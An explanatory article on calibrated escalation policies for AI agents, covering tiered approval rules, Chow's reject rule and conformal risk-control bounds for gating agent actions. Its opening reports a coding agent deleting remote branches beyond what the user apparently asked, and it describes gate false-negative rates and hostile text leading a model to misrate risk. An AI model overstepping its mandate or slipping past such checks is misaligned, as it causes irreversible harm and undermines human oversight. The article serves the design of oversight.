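# When Should an AI Agent Ask First? Calibrated Escalation to Human Approval

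## What an escalation policy decides

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. An escalation policy is the rule that determines which of those actions the agent may take alone and which need someone's approval first. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went too far. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and teams usually keep copies of their branches both on each developer's machine (local) and on a shared server (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, picked out names that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

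Each such step is an action, and a gate is the component that checks every proposed action before it takes effect. The gate can run the action, block it, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person approves or rejects it. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). File reads and edits inside the project folder run without a check. Shell commands and most other actions go to a second language model, which would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the gate stops the agent and escalates to the user.

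If an escalation policy wrongly lets an action run, the result is whatever harm the action does. Blocking a harmless action loses the work it would have done, and escalating takes a reviewer's time whether or not the action is harmful. An escalation is a request for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios, distinguishes a request for permission (may the agent permanently delete this file?) from a request for a missing fact (which of two files with the same name does the user mean?). An agent can need permission even when it knows every fact it needs.

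### Fixed tiers

Engineers commonly write an escalation policy without statistics, by sorting kinds of action into tiers based on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) orders the rules so that deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and any action that neither covers goes to a person.

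Governments have taken the same position. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, asks for approval checkpoints at high-stakes or irreversible actions.

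Tiers need no record of past harm, so an operator can apply them on the day an agent enters service. An auditor can read them, and the same action always gets the same verdict. They are also hard to manipulate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that hostile text in a request could lead a language model to rate the request as low-risk, so it has deterministic rules make the final decision. Language models also follow explicit rules well. Pochampally gave three models written policies and measured balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases where the model should act and accuracy on cases where it should ask) at 97.3 to 100 per cent. All six errors were unnecessary questions.

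Tiers fail when their rules can't distinguish a risky use of a tool from a routine one. A rule based only on the tool's name, for example, treats both the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of `git push`, the command that sends code to a server. The same push is routine if it goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. Pochampally gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of that instruction, but deleting it permanently is riskier.

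A policy can often agree with human judgement and still have this weakness. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models in the study. Yet it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each pair identical except for one feature such as reversibility. The models changed their decisions in the expected direction in 45.8 to 70.8 per cent of pairs.

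Finer rules recover some of the loss. A rule can read a command's arguments and treat moving a file to the Trash differently from deleting it permanently, and Claude Code's gate now checks whether the destination of a push is public. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* notes that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a maintenance burden. Some differences, however, lie outside the action. In one of Pochampally's pairs, the same calendar edit follows either an instruction to move a meeting to 3 PM or a request to look for conflicts. The tool and the arguments are identical in both cases, so no list of tools and arguments can separate them. The branch deletion is a similar case, because the same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

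Some designers therefore add a score. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), says an agent should escalate if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the action's cost exceeds a spending limit. The textbook leaves the probability threshold as a symbol, so someone still has to choose its value. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds both rules and scores in current products. Claude Code and Copilot CLI let users write rules that allow an action, deny it or require approval, while the code editor Cursor estimates risk and interrupts the user only above a threshold.

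### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out when a machine that recognises printed characters should guess at a smudged letter and when it should set the letter aside for a person to inspect. His 1970 paper "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff", reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), credits the rule to a paper he wrote in 1957. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace this branch of machine learning to 1970 work by Chow and by Hellman.

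For an agent the rule is a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of one review. Running the action has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Sending it to a perfect reviewer, who rejects every harmful action and approves every harmless one, costs *c* whatever *p* may be. Escalation is cheaper when

*p* × *H* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / *H*.

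Chow's own formula also includes a cost for correct decisions. The threshold is (*c* − *k*) / (*H* − *k*), where *c* is the cost of a reject, *H* is the cost of an error, and *k* is the cost of a correct decision. When *k* is zero, the threshold reduces to *c* / *H*.

Suppose a harmful action would cost $10,000 and a review costs $2. The threshold is 2 / 10,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A gate should therefore escalate even an action it estimates is 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless, because the remaining risk of one in 1,000 is five times the threshold. If the possible loss is only $100, the threshold rises to one in 50. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every harmful action. A fixed tier sorts actions by the possible loss, *H*, alone and treats the probability of harm, *p*, as the same for every use of a tool.

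The same scheme covers blocking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule for two classes as choosing one class when its probability is high enough, choosing the other when that probability is low enough, and abstaining in between. Chow assumed one cost for all errors, which does not suit an agent, since wrongly blocking an action usually costs far less than wrongly running one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining. If wrongly blocking an action wastes $20 of work and a review costs $2, blocking is cheaper than review when (1 − *p*) × $20 is less than $2, or when *p* exceeds 0.9. The gate would run actions with *p* below 0.0002, block those above 0.9 and escalate the rest.

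### The trade-off between execution and harm

The execution rate is the share of proposed actions that run without a person. Lowering the threshold reduces both harm and the execution rate, but each further step prevents less harm per additional action sent for review. Suppose a hypothetical agent proposes 10,000 actions. The chance of harm is one in 10,000 for 8,000 of them, one in 1,000 for another 1,500, one in 100 for another 400, and one in five for the last 100. With the same $10,000 loss, $2 review and perfect reviewer, and leaving blocking aside, the possible policies compare as follows.

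| Actions escalated | Execution rate | Expected harmful actions run | Cost of reviews | Expected loss from harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26.3 | $0 | $263,000 | $263,000 |
| Riskiest 100 | 99% | 6.3 | $200 | $63,000 | $63,200 |
| Riskiest 500 | 95% | 2.3 | $1,000 | $23,000 | $24,000 |
| Riskiest 2,000 | 80% | 0.8 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| All | 0% | 0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

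The first 100 reviews prevent 20 harmful actions, or one per five reviews. The next 400 prevent four, or one per 100 reviews, and the next 1,500 prevent 1.5, or one per 1,000. Reviewing the remaining 8,000 actions would take 10,000 reviews per harmful action prevented, which means spending $20,000 to avert a $10,000 loss. The threshold of 0.0002 selects the cheapest policy in the table. Chow proved that the threshold equals the slope of the curve relating errors to rejects, so in general each further cut in errors takes more rejects than the last.

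Measurements of Claude Code's gate show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that a fast first check stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions (the false positive rate) and let through 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones (the false negative rate). Adding a slower second check, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false positive rate to 0.4 per cent but raised the false negative rate to 17 per cent. The false negative rates are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

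Without a risk score, an operator can only compare averages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through that case and concludes that the operator should review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. The invented agent's average expected harm is $26.30 per action, so this rule would send all 10,000 actions to a person, at a total cost of $20,000. Sorting the actions by risk instead saves $8,000.

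The same work adds that an agent's actions, unlike Chow's letters, build on one another, so an early mistake can spread. If *a* is the share of actions that run unreviewed, *h* the expected harm of one such action, and β the strength of the spread, the expected cost per action is (1 − *a*)*c* + *a* *h*(1 + β*a*). Reviewing only some actions can then have the lowest expected cost, even when harm per action is below the cost of review. In the worked example, with harm at a third of review cost, the best policy still reviews about a fifth of actions. Chow's rule treats each action separately, so it sets the threshold too high for long tasks in which errors spread.

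### Calibrated scores and labelled cases

Chow's threshold applies to the true probability of harm, but a gate has only an estimate of it, called a risk score. The score is calibrated if about one in a hundred actions scored at 0.01 is harmful, and the same holds for every other score. If a score understates risk tenfold, actions scored at 0.0002 do harm once in 500 times, and the gate accepts an expected loss of $20 to save a $2 review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

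Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A score that gave every action of the invented agent the average risk, 0.00263, would be perfectly calibrated but could not separate riskier actions from safer ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this problem in language models that had to decide, before attempting a maths question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One model chose to attempt 82.4 per cent of the questions, almost exactly the 81.8 per cent it could solve, but only 79.0 per cent of its individual decisions were right.

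A risk score can be good enough for escalation without being fully calibrated. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case falls on. Whether an action's risk is 0.3 or 0.6 makes no difference if both lead to escalation. At a threshold of one in 5,000, however, even this is hard to verify, since 5,000 labelled actions with exactly that risk would include one harmful action on average.

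Distribution-free methods don't need calibrated probabilities. They use a calibration set, a collection of past actions with known outcomes that developers keep separate from the data used to train the score. The operator sets a risk budget, α, which is the highest harm rate they will accept. The method counts how many harmful past actions each candidate threshold would have let through, then picks a threshold that keeps harm within the budget after adding a formula-based margin for sampling error. Only the order of the scores matters, so they can be on any scale. The main effect of a poor score is that more actions have to go to a person to keep harm within the same budget.

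The counts depend on labels that people do not always agree on. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer-science students, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.543 (1 is perfect) on whether an agent should act or hold back.

"Distribution-free" means that the method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores or harms. It does assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past and future cases together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a grocer mixes a crate of apples thoroughly and cuts open twenty to check for rot. Those twenty are a fair guide to the next apple, because any apple could equally well have been among them. If the grocer cuts open only the top layer and sells from the bottom, where the fruit is bruised, the sample is a poor guide to what customers get. An agent's past actions are a similarly poor guide to its future actions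 if it has since acquired new tools or new users.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain, which need different treatment. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the classes overlap in everything the model can observe, as when users sometimes want a deletion command run and sometimes don't. Novelty rejection covers cases too unlike the training data for the model to judge. A threshold on a risk score handles ambiguity if the score reflects it, but an unfamiliar action may get a low score because the training data contained nothing like it.

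Judging whether labelled cases can supply a dependable threshold takes both mathematics and evidence. Proofs show what follows if the cases are exchangeable, but not whether a given agent's actions meet that condition. Researchers can plant dangerous actions in experiments and count how many a score, a gate or a reviewer catches, though the planted cases may not resemble those in daily use. Field records of coding agents, medical screening, driverless cars and official statistics come from daily use, where serious harm is rare and missed cases may go unnoticed.

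## How a threshold gets a guaranteed bound

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to calculate a threshold from a calibration set by counting. The method works for any loss that has an upper limit and never falls as a system becomes more permissive.

For a gate, the developer first computes the risk score of each of the *n* actions in the calibration set. At a candidate threshold τ, an action has a loss of 1 if it was harmful and its score is no higher than τ, because the gate would have run it. Every other action has a loss of 0, including harmful ones that the gate would have escalated. The developer then chooses the largest τ for which

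(total loss at τ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

If past and future actions are exchangeable, the chance that the next action is harmful and runs without approval is at most α. The bound does not cover harmful actions that a reviewer approves by mistake.

Suppose the calibration set holds 999 actions and the risk budget is 0.01. The total loss plus one may not exceed 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the gate may run at most nine of the harmful actions in the set. The developer sorts the harmful actions from lowest score to highest and finds the tenth. If its score is 0.34, the gate runs every action that scores below 0.34 and escalates the rest. The harmless actions don't affect the threshold, but the number of them that score below 0.34 largely determines the execution rate. If the set contains nine or fewer harmful actions, every threshold qualifies and the gate escalates nothing.

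To prove the bound for this example, we pool the 999 calibration actions with the next action and rank the harmful ones from lowest score to highest, assuming no ties. If the next action is harmful and ranks eleventh or higher, at least ten harmful calibration actions score below it, so it lies above the threshold and the gate escalates it. It can therefore do harm only if it is one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful actions. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 actions is equally likely to be the one that came last, so the chance of harm is at most 10 in 1,000, which is the budget.

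The general proof compares two thresholds. The first is the one a developer would choose if the outcome of the next action were already known. It depends on the pool of *n* + 1 actions but not on their order, so by exchangeability its expected loss on the next action equals its average loss over the pool, which is at most α by construction. The second is the threshold the developer can compute without knowing that outcome. The "+1" in the formula assumes the worst case, that the next action is harmful and gets run, so the second threshold is never higher than the first. Lowering a threshold never adds loss, so the second threshold's expected loss is also at most α.

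Leaving out the "+1" breaks the guarantee. With 100 calibration actions and a budget of 1 per cent, a developer who only kept the observed harm rate within budget would let one harmful action through. By the same ranking argument, the expected harm rate could then reach 2 in 101, almost twice the budget.

The method also leaves little of the budget unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss falls short of α by no more than 2/(*n* + 1) if scores rarely tie and there is enough harm for the budget to matter. They tested the method on images of the gut, where the loss was the share of each polyp that a model failed to mark and the budget was 10 per cent. The loss averaged 9.87 per cent over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images.

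### Marginal and selective harm rates

Conformal risk control bounds the marginal harm rate, which is the number of harmful actions run without approval divided by the number of all proposed actions, including those sent to a person. The selective harm rate has the same numerator but is divided by the number of actions that ran, so it equals the marginal rate divided by the execution rate.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and the gate runs 2,000 of them, of which 100 are harmful. The marginal harm rate is 1 per cent of all proposals, and the selective harm rate is 5 per cent of the actions run. A gate with a worthless risk score could produce the same figures by running a random fifth of the proposals, if 5 per cent of all proposals were harmful. It would meet the budget only by running fewer actions, without separating harmful actions from safe ones.

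The two rates are easy to confuse. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the conformal formula for a phone agent and describes a budget of 0.01 as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula limits harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposals.

The choice between the marginal and selective rates depends on what the operator wants to limit. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the marginal rate when there is a fixed limit on total harm. A marginal rate of α over 10,000 proposals means at most 10,000 × α harmful actions on average, however many of the proposals run. The paper recommends the selective rate when every case that goes ahead should be low-risk. A user deciding how far to trust an action the agent took on its own needs the selective rate.

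A marginal budget can also be too loose to stop any action. The invented agent that proposed 10,000 actions has a harm rate of 0.263 per cent with no gate, so a budget of 1 per cent would let it run everything. The cheapest policy in that example let through 0.8 harmful actions per 10,000 proposals, so the matching budget is 0.008 per cent.

Both rates depend on what counts as one case. *G-CARB* (2026) points out that harm per executed step can be small while the chance of harm in a whole task is high. If an agent takes 50 actions per task and one in 1,000 is harmful, as many as 5 per cent of its tasks could include a harmful action. *G-CARB* therefore records harm over the whole task and calibrates on tasks instead of single actions. The conformal formula is unchanged, but *n* becomes the number of past tasks, which is smaller than the number of past actions.

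### Bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ

Conformal risk control bounds the average loss over random draws of both the calibration set and the next action, but an operator usually collects one calibration set and uses its threshold for months. In the polyp experiment, the average loss was within the 10 per cent budget, but the standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the budget.

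The spread is wider when the budget is small. In the example with 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1 per cent, if harm is common enough for the budget to bind, about 46 per cent of calibration sets would yield a threshold whose true marginal harm rate is above 1 per cent. About one set in 20 would yield a rate above 1.6 per cent. Other sets would yield rates low enough to keep the average within budget.

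A second family of methods adds a failure probability, δ. With δ = 0.05, at most 5 per cent of calibration sets lead to a threshold that exceeds the budget. This stricter guarantee allows fewer harmful actions to run in calibration. If the true harm rate at some fixed threshold were exactly 1 per cent, the number of harmful actions run among 999 would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The chance of four or fewer would be 2.9 per cent, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.7 per cent. The developer can therefore accept at most four at δ = 0.05, compared with nine for the bound on average. This calculation requires the calibration actions to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

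Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the exact binomial bound to the selective rate. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, counts the errors among only the calibration cases that a threshold would accept, then computes the highest error rate consistent with that count. It searches for the threshold by repeated halving, which takes 13 steps for about 5,000 cases, and divides δ by the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier was 93.5 per cent accurate. With a target error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.001, the method accepted 78.6 per cent of the test images and misclassified 0.92 per cent of those. With a target of 2 per cent, it accepted 84.7 per cent.

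They divided δ because each test has some chance of passing an unsafe threshold by luck, and a developer who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has 100 chances to make that mistake. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a standard multiple testing problem. For each threshold, the developer starts from the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, then calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration data would be if that were true. The developer certifies the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

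The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. The smaller the harm budget, the more extra cases this requires. Certifying a selective rate of 1 per cent at δ = 0.05 takes 299 executed cases without harm for a single threshold. With 100 thresholds, each test has to pass at 0.0005, which takes 757 cases.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty. The developer orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, and tests each at the full δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the gate uses the last threshold that passed. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, regardless of the number of thresholds.

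The order must not depend on the calibration outcomes. If the scan starts at a very strict threshold, few actions run and the first test may fail for lack of data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) starts from thresholds that accept at least 20 cases. But at a budget of 1 per cent, a scan that began with 20 executed actions would stop immediately, however safe the gate was.

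Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several limits at once. A threshold passes only if the data support every limit, so an operator could bound both the harm rate and the share of harmless actions sent to a person. In one of their image experiments with two limits and δ = 0.1, the best procedure exceeded its targets in 10 per cent of random splits, which matches the failure rate they had allowed.

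The correction for testing multiple thresholds is easy to leave out of an implementation. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves its bound for a grid of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the size of the grid. The proof does not cover the paper's printed algorithm, which tests every observed score at the full δ and continues after failures.

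### An application: *Trust or Escalate*

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used fixed-sequence testing in *Trust or Escalate* to decide when a language model can stand in for human judges. The task was to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. A small, cheap model judged first. If its confidence was below a calibrated threshold, the case went to a larger model, then to an even larger one, and the system abstained if none was confident enough. To measure confidence, they prompted each model with the past choices of five annotators in turn and checked how much the simulated annotators agreed.

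The target was 90 per cent agreement with the human majority on the cases the system judged, with 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1. The system met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 random splits and judged 55.7 per cent of cases. Accepting every judgement for which GPT-4 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42.0 per cent of splits.

They also tried choosing the GPT-4 threshold so that the observed error rate on the calibration set was below 10 per cent, without a margin for sampling error. This met the target in only 47.5 per cent of splits, because a threshold set right at the limit is about as likely to give an error rate above it as below it on new data. With this threshold, GPT-4 judged 57.7 per cent of cases, only two percentage points more than the system with a guarantee, although the comparison is not exact because the guaranteed system used three models.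 With a 10 per cent error budget and a few hundred labels, adding a guarantee can mean judging only slightly fewer cases.

### How many labelled cases a small budget needs

Budgets for agents may need to be far below 10 per cent, and the amount of data then depends heavily on the choice of bound. The exact binomial bound is the tightest of the usual ones for outcomes that are either harmful or harmless. If the gate would have run *n* calibration actions and none was harmful, it certifies a selective harm rate of α once

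(1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ.

The left side is the chance of *n* harmless actions in a row if the true harm rate were α.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including partial losses. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) to the observed average. The margin is the same whether the losses vary a lot or hardly at all, which makes it wasteful when harm is rare. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the observed losses, σ². In the form that Kotte gives, the margin is

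√(2σ² ln(2/δ) / *n*) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1)).

When no harm has occurred, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* rate of Hoeffding's margin.

The table gives the minimum number of cases needed to certify each budget when none of the executed actions was harmful. The last three rows use δ = 0.05.

| Bound | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
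|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, on average | 99 | 999 |
| Exact binomial | 299 | 2,995 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | about 1.5 million |

The figures for conformal risk control count all calibration actions, because that method bounds the marginal rate. The other rows bound the selective rate here, so their figures count only actions that the gate would have run. If the gate would run 20 per cent of actions, getting 299 of these requires about 1,500 labelled actions, and getting 2,995 requires about 15,000.

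These are minimums, and a single harmful action among those executed raises them sharply. With one harmful action, the exact binomial bound needs 473 executed cases to certify a limit of 1 per cent, and with two it needs 628. For the invented agent's marginal budget of 0.00008, conformal risk control needs at least 12,499 calibration actions. A guarantee with 95 per cent confidence needs about 37,400, again assuming that none of the executed actions causes harm.

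Betting gives another bound for partial losses. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that losses will stay below α. If the true average loss were α or more, the gambler would on average lose money or break even, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units would be at most δ. Reaching 1/δ units is therefore strong evidence that the true average loss is below α.

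Kotte compared the three bounds for partial losses on language models that extracted names, filled in data fields, answered questions and classified text. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset and score, the Bernstein bound certified 72, and the betting bound certified 80. Most combinations failed under all three, largely because the models' error rates were far above the targets. At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound sometimes beat the Bernstein bound, so the choice of bound depends on the target as well as the data.

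### Bounding the selective rate on average

Fixed-sequence testing bounds the selective rate with high probability. Several recent works look for a rule that bounds it on average and needs less data, as conformal risk control does for the marginal rate. This is difficult because the selective rate is a ratio with a random denominator, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes. The denominator is the number of actions run, which depends on the threshold. Because a system can meet a selective budget trivially by accepting almost nothing, the paper certifies the system's acceptance rate and net benefit alongside the risk.

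The limit on the selective rate can be written without a ratio. The rate is at most α if the average of a new loss is zero or less. This loss is 1 − α for a harmful action that runs, −α for a harmless action that runs, and 0 for an escalated action. With a budget α of 20 per cent, four harmless actions that run offset one harmful one. *LEC* (2025) builds a calibration method on this constraint.

The new loss, however, can fall as the gate becomes more permissive, because each extra harmless action reduces it. The proof of conformal risk control requires that the loss never fall in this way. As the threshold rises, the running total moves up and down, so a rule that picks the highest threshold with an acceptable total tends to pick one where the total is low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and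 colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to the guarantee in *LEC*. With 25 calibration cases and a budget of 20 per cent, the *LEC* rule produces a selective error rate of 20.8 per cent.

Repairs add a correction for this luck. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. The less it moves, the closer the bound is to α. If *K* is the largest shift, counted in ranks, the error rate can exceed α by up to 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1), where E[*K*] is the average of *K* over possible datasets. With 999 cases, a budget of 1 per cent and an average shift of five ranks, the excess is 0.99 percentage points, so the error rate could reach 1.99 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that the excess must also be divided by the execution rate, which would make it five times as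 large for a gate that runs a fifth of actions.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse the same problem for a fixed grid of thresholds in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. They show that the conformal rule exceeds its budget by at most an amount proportional to √(log *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of thresholds and *n* the number of cases, and that no bound for this rule can shrink faster in general. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 cases, the bound on the excess is 1.78 percentage points, which is tolerable if the budget is 20 per cent but useless if it is 1 per cent. With 100,000 cases, the bound is still 0.56 points.

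Wang and colleagues aim for the exact budget instead. They use separate data to certify a threshold that leaves a safety margin, then use the final calibration set to raise it by a limited number of ranks. On common-sense questions with a 20 per cent budget, this increased the share of answers that one model could give from 67.3 to 77.5 per cent, with an error rate of 7.8 per cent. Learn then Test still accepted more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies to the threshold in use. On this evidence, an operator who wants a selective bound gains little from the newer rules.

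Bai and Jin use e-values instead. They compute an e-value for each new case from its score and the calibration set. An e-value here is a non-negative number whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. If the gate runs an action only when its e-value is at least 1/α, the loss from each action that runs is at most α times the product of its loss and e-value. Since that product averages at most 1, the marginal rate is at most α. For the selective rate, they apply a related procedure to a batch of cases and bound the average loss per accepted case, counting a batch with no accepted cases as zero. This suits a laboratory choosing among thousands of drug candidates, but a gate usually decides on one action at a time, and for a batch of one their selective measure is the same as the marginal one.

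| Method | Harm rate it bounds | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Marginal | Average over calibration sets |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective | Probability 1 − δ |
| Learn then Test | Either, depending on the loss tested | Probability 1 − δ |
| *LEC* | Selective | Disproved by counterexample |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective | Average over final calibration sets, with probability 1 − δ for the cautious starting threshold |
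| Bai and Jin | Marginal, or selective over a batch | Average over calibration sets |

### Weighting harm by severity

Conformal risk control can weigh harmful actions by severity instead of counting each as 1, so a deleted database can count for more than a misfiled note. The loss can be any amount up to a cap *B*. The "+1" in the formula then becomes "+*B*", because the next action's loss could be as large as *B*, and the budget α becomes a limit on the average loss per proposed action.

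Suppose an operator caps losses at $10,000 per action, accepts an average loss of $1 per proposed action and has 19,999 calibration actions. The total loss from the calibration actions the gate lets run, plus $10,000, may not exceed $20,000. Those actions may therefore lose up to $10,000 in total, which could be one $10,000 mistake or a hundred $100 mistakes.

The cap determines how much data the operator needs. Even with no observed loss, the calibration set must hold at least *B*/α − 1 actions, or 9,999 in this example. Raising the cap to $100,000 raises the minimum to 99,999. Lowering the cap reduces the data needed, but any loss above the cap is counted as equal to the cap, so the guarantee understates the largest losses.

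The risk score should include severity, as the loss does. A score based on probability alone ranks a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 as safer than a 5 per cent chance of losing $10, although the first has an expected loss of $100 and the second 50 cents. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by its estimated consequence, scored from 0 to 1. Expected losses can be added across the steps of a task, even when the steps depend on one another, so a controller can keep a running total. The conformal bound still holds when the estimated consequences are wrong, provided the losses recorded in the calibration set are correct.

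In an average, many small savings can still offset one large loss. Separate risk budgets prevent this. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sorts the fields of a tool call by their role and gives each role its own threshold and risk budget, using the same conformal formula. An operator could likewise set a strict budget for irreversible actions and a looser one for the rest. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, at least 99 for a budget of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. That can be difficult for the most dangerous kinds of action, which are often the rarest. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* pools the high-risk roles that it cannot certify individually and gives them a shared threshold.

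## What the bounds cannot promise even in stable conditions

A valid bound can be of little use even when an agent's past and future actions are exchangeable. It may require the gate to escalate most actions, or it may hold even if the gate lets every catastrophic action run.

### The abstention floor

A system that errs more often than its budget allows has to withhold some cases, however good its risk score. Kotte derives the minimum for the selective rate. Let μ be the base error rate, meaning the error rate if every case went ahead, and let *p* be the share of cases that do go ahead. If the system meets its budget, errors among those cases make up at most α*p* of all cases. The withheld cases can add at most 1 − *p*, even if every one of them is an error. Therefore

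μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*), which rearranges to 1 − *p* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte's example is a language model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in news text. Its average error is 0.24 and the target is 0.10, so it must withhold at least 15.6 per cent of cases (0.14 / 0.90). With the same target, a model with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 0.42 must withhold at least 35.6 per cent. More calibration data cannot lower this floor, because the formula does not include the size of the calibration set. For the marginal rate, the floor is the average error minus the target (μ − α), or 14 per cent in the first example.

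A system reaches the floor only if its score ranks every error as riskier than every correct answer. Using a worthless score is the same as withholding cases at random, so the error rate among the cases that go ahead stays at 24 per cent. Real scores fall in between. Kotte measured the chance that a score ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best general-purpose score, which checks whether repeated answers agree, achieved between 0.60 and 0.82 depending on the dataset.

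The betting bound certified 80 of Kotte's 716 combinations, at targets from 5 to 20 per cent, and all 80 stayed within their targets on the test data. Of these, 72 came from the 88 combinations whose losses varied little, and only eight came from the other 628. On one set of trivia questions, the models were wrong about 80 per cent of the time, and no combination passed even at a 20 per cent target. Kotte tested text outputs rather than actions, but the floor follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any gate. An operator can estimate μ from a labelled sample to learn whether a target is practical before calibrating.

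### When harm is rarer than the budget

Agents usually pose the opposite problem, because most of their actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 permanently deletes a database, no other action does harm, and the risk budget is 1 per cent. The gate can let every deletion through without asking and use only a hundredth of that budget.

One reply is to bound the share of dangerous actions that run (the false negative rate) by applying the conformal formula to a calibration set of only dangerous actions. Keeping the average false negative rate to 5 per cent requires at least 19 such actions, and keeping it to 1 per cent requires at least 99. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* points out that such a bound stays the same whether attacks are common or rare. But collecting the cases can take a long time. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, finding 99 dangerous actions takes about 990,000 proposals.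 The bound also doesn't limit how many harmless actions the gate stops.

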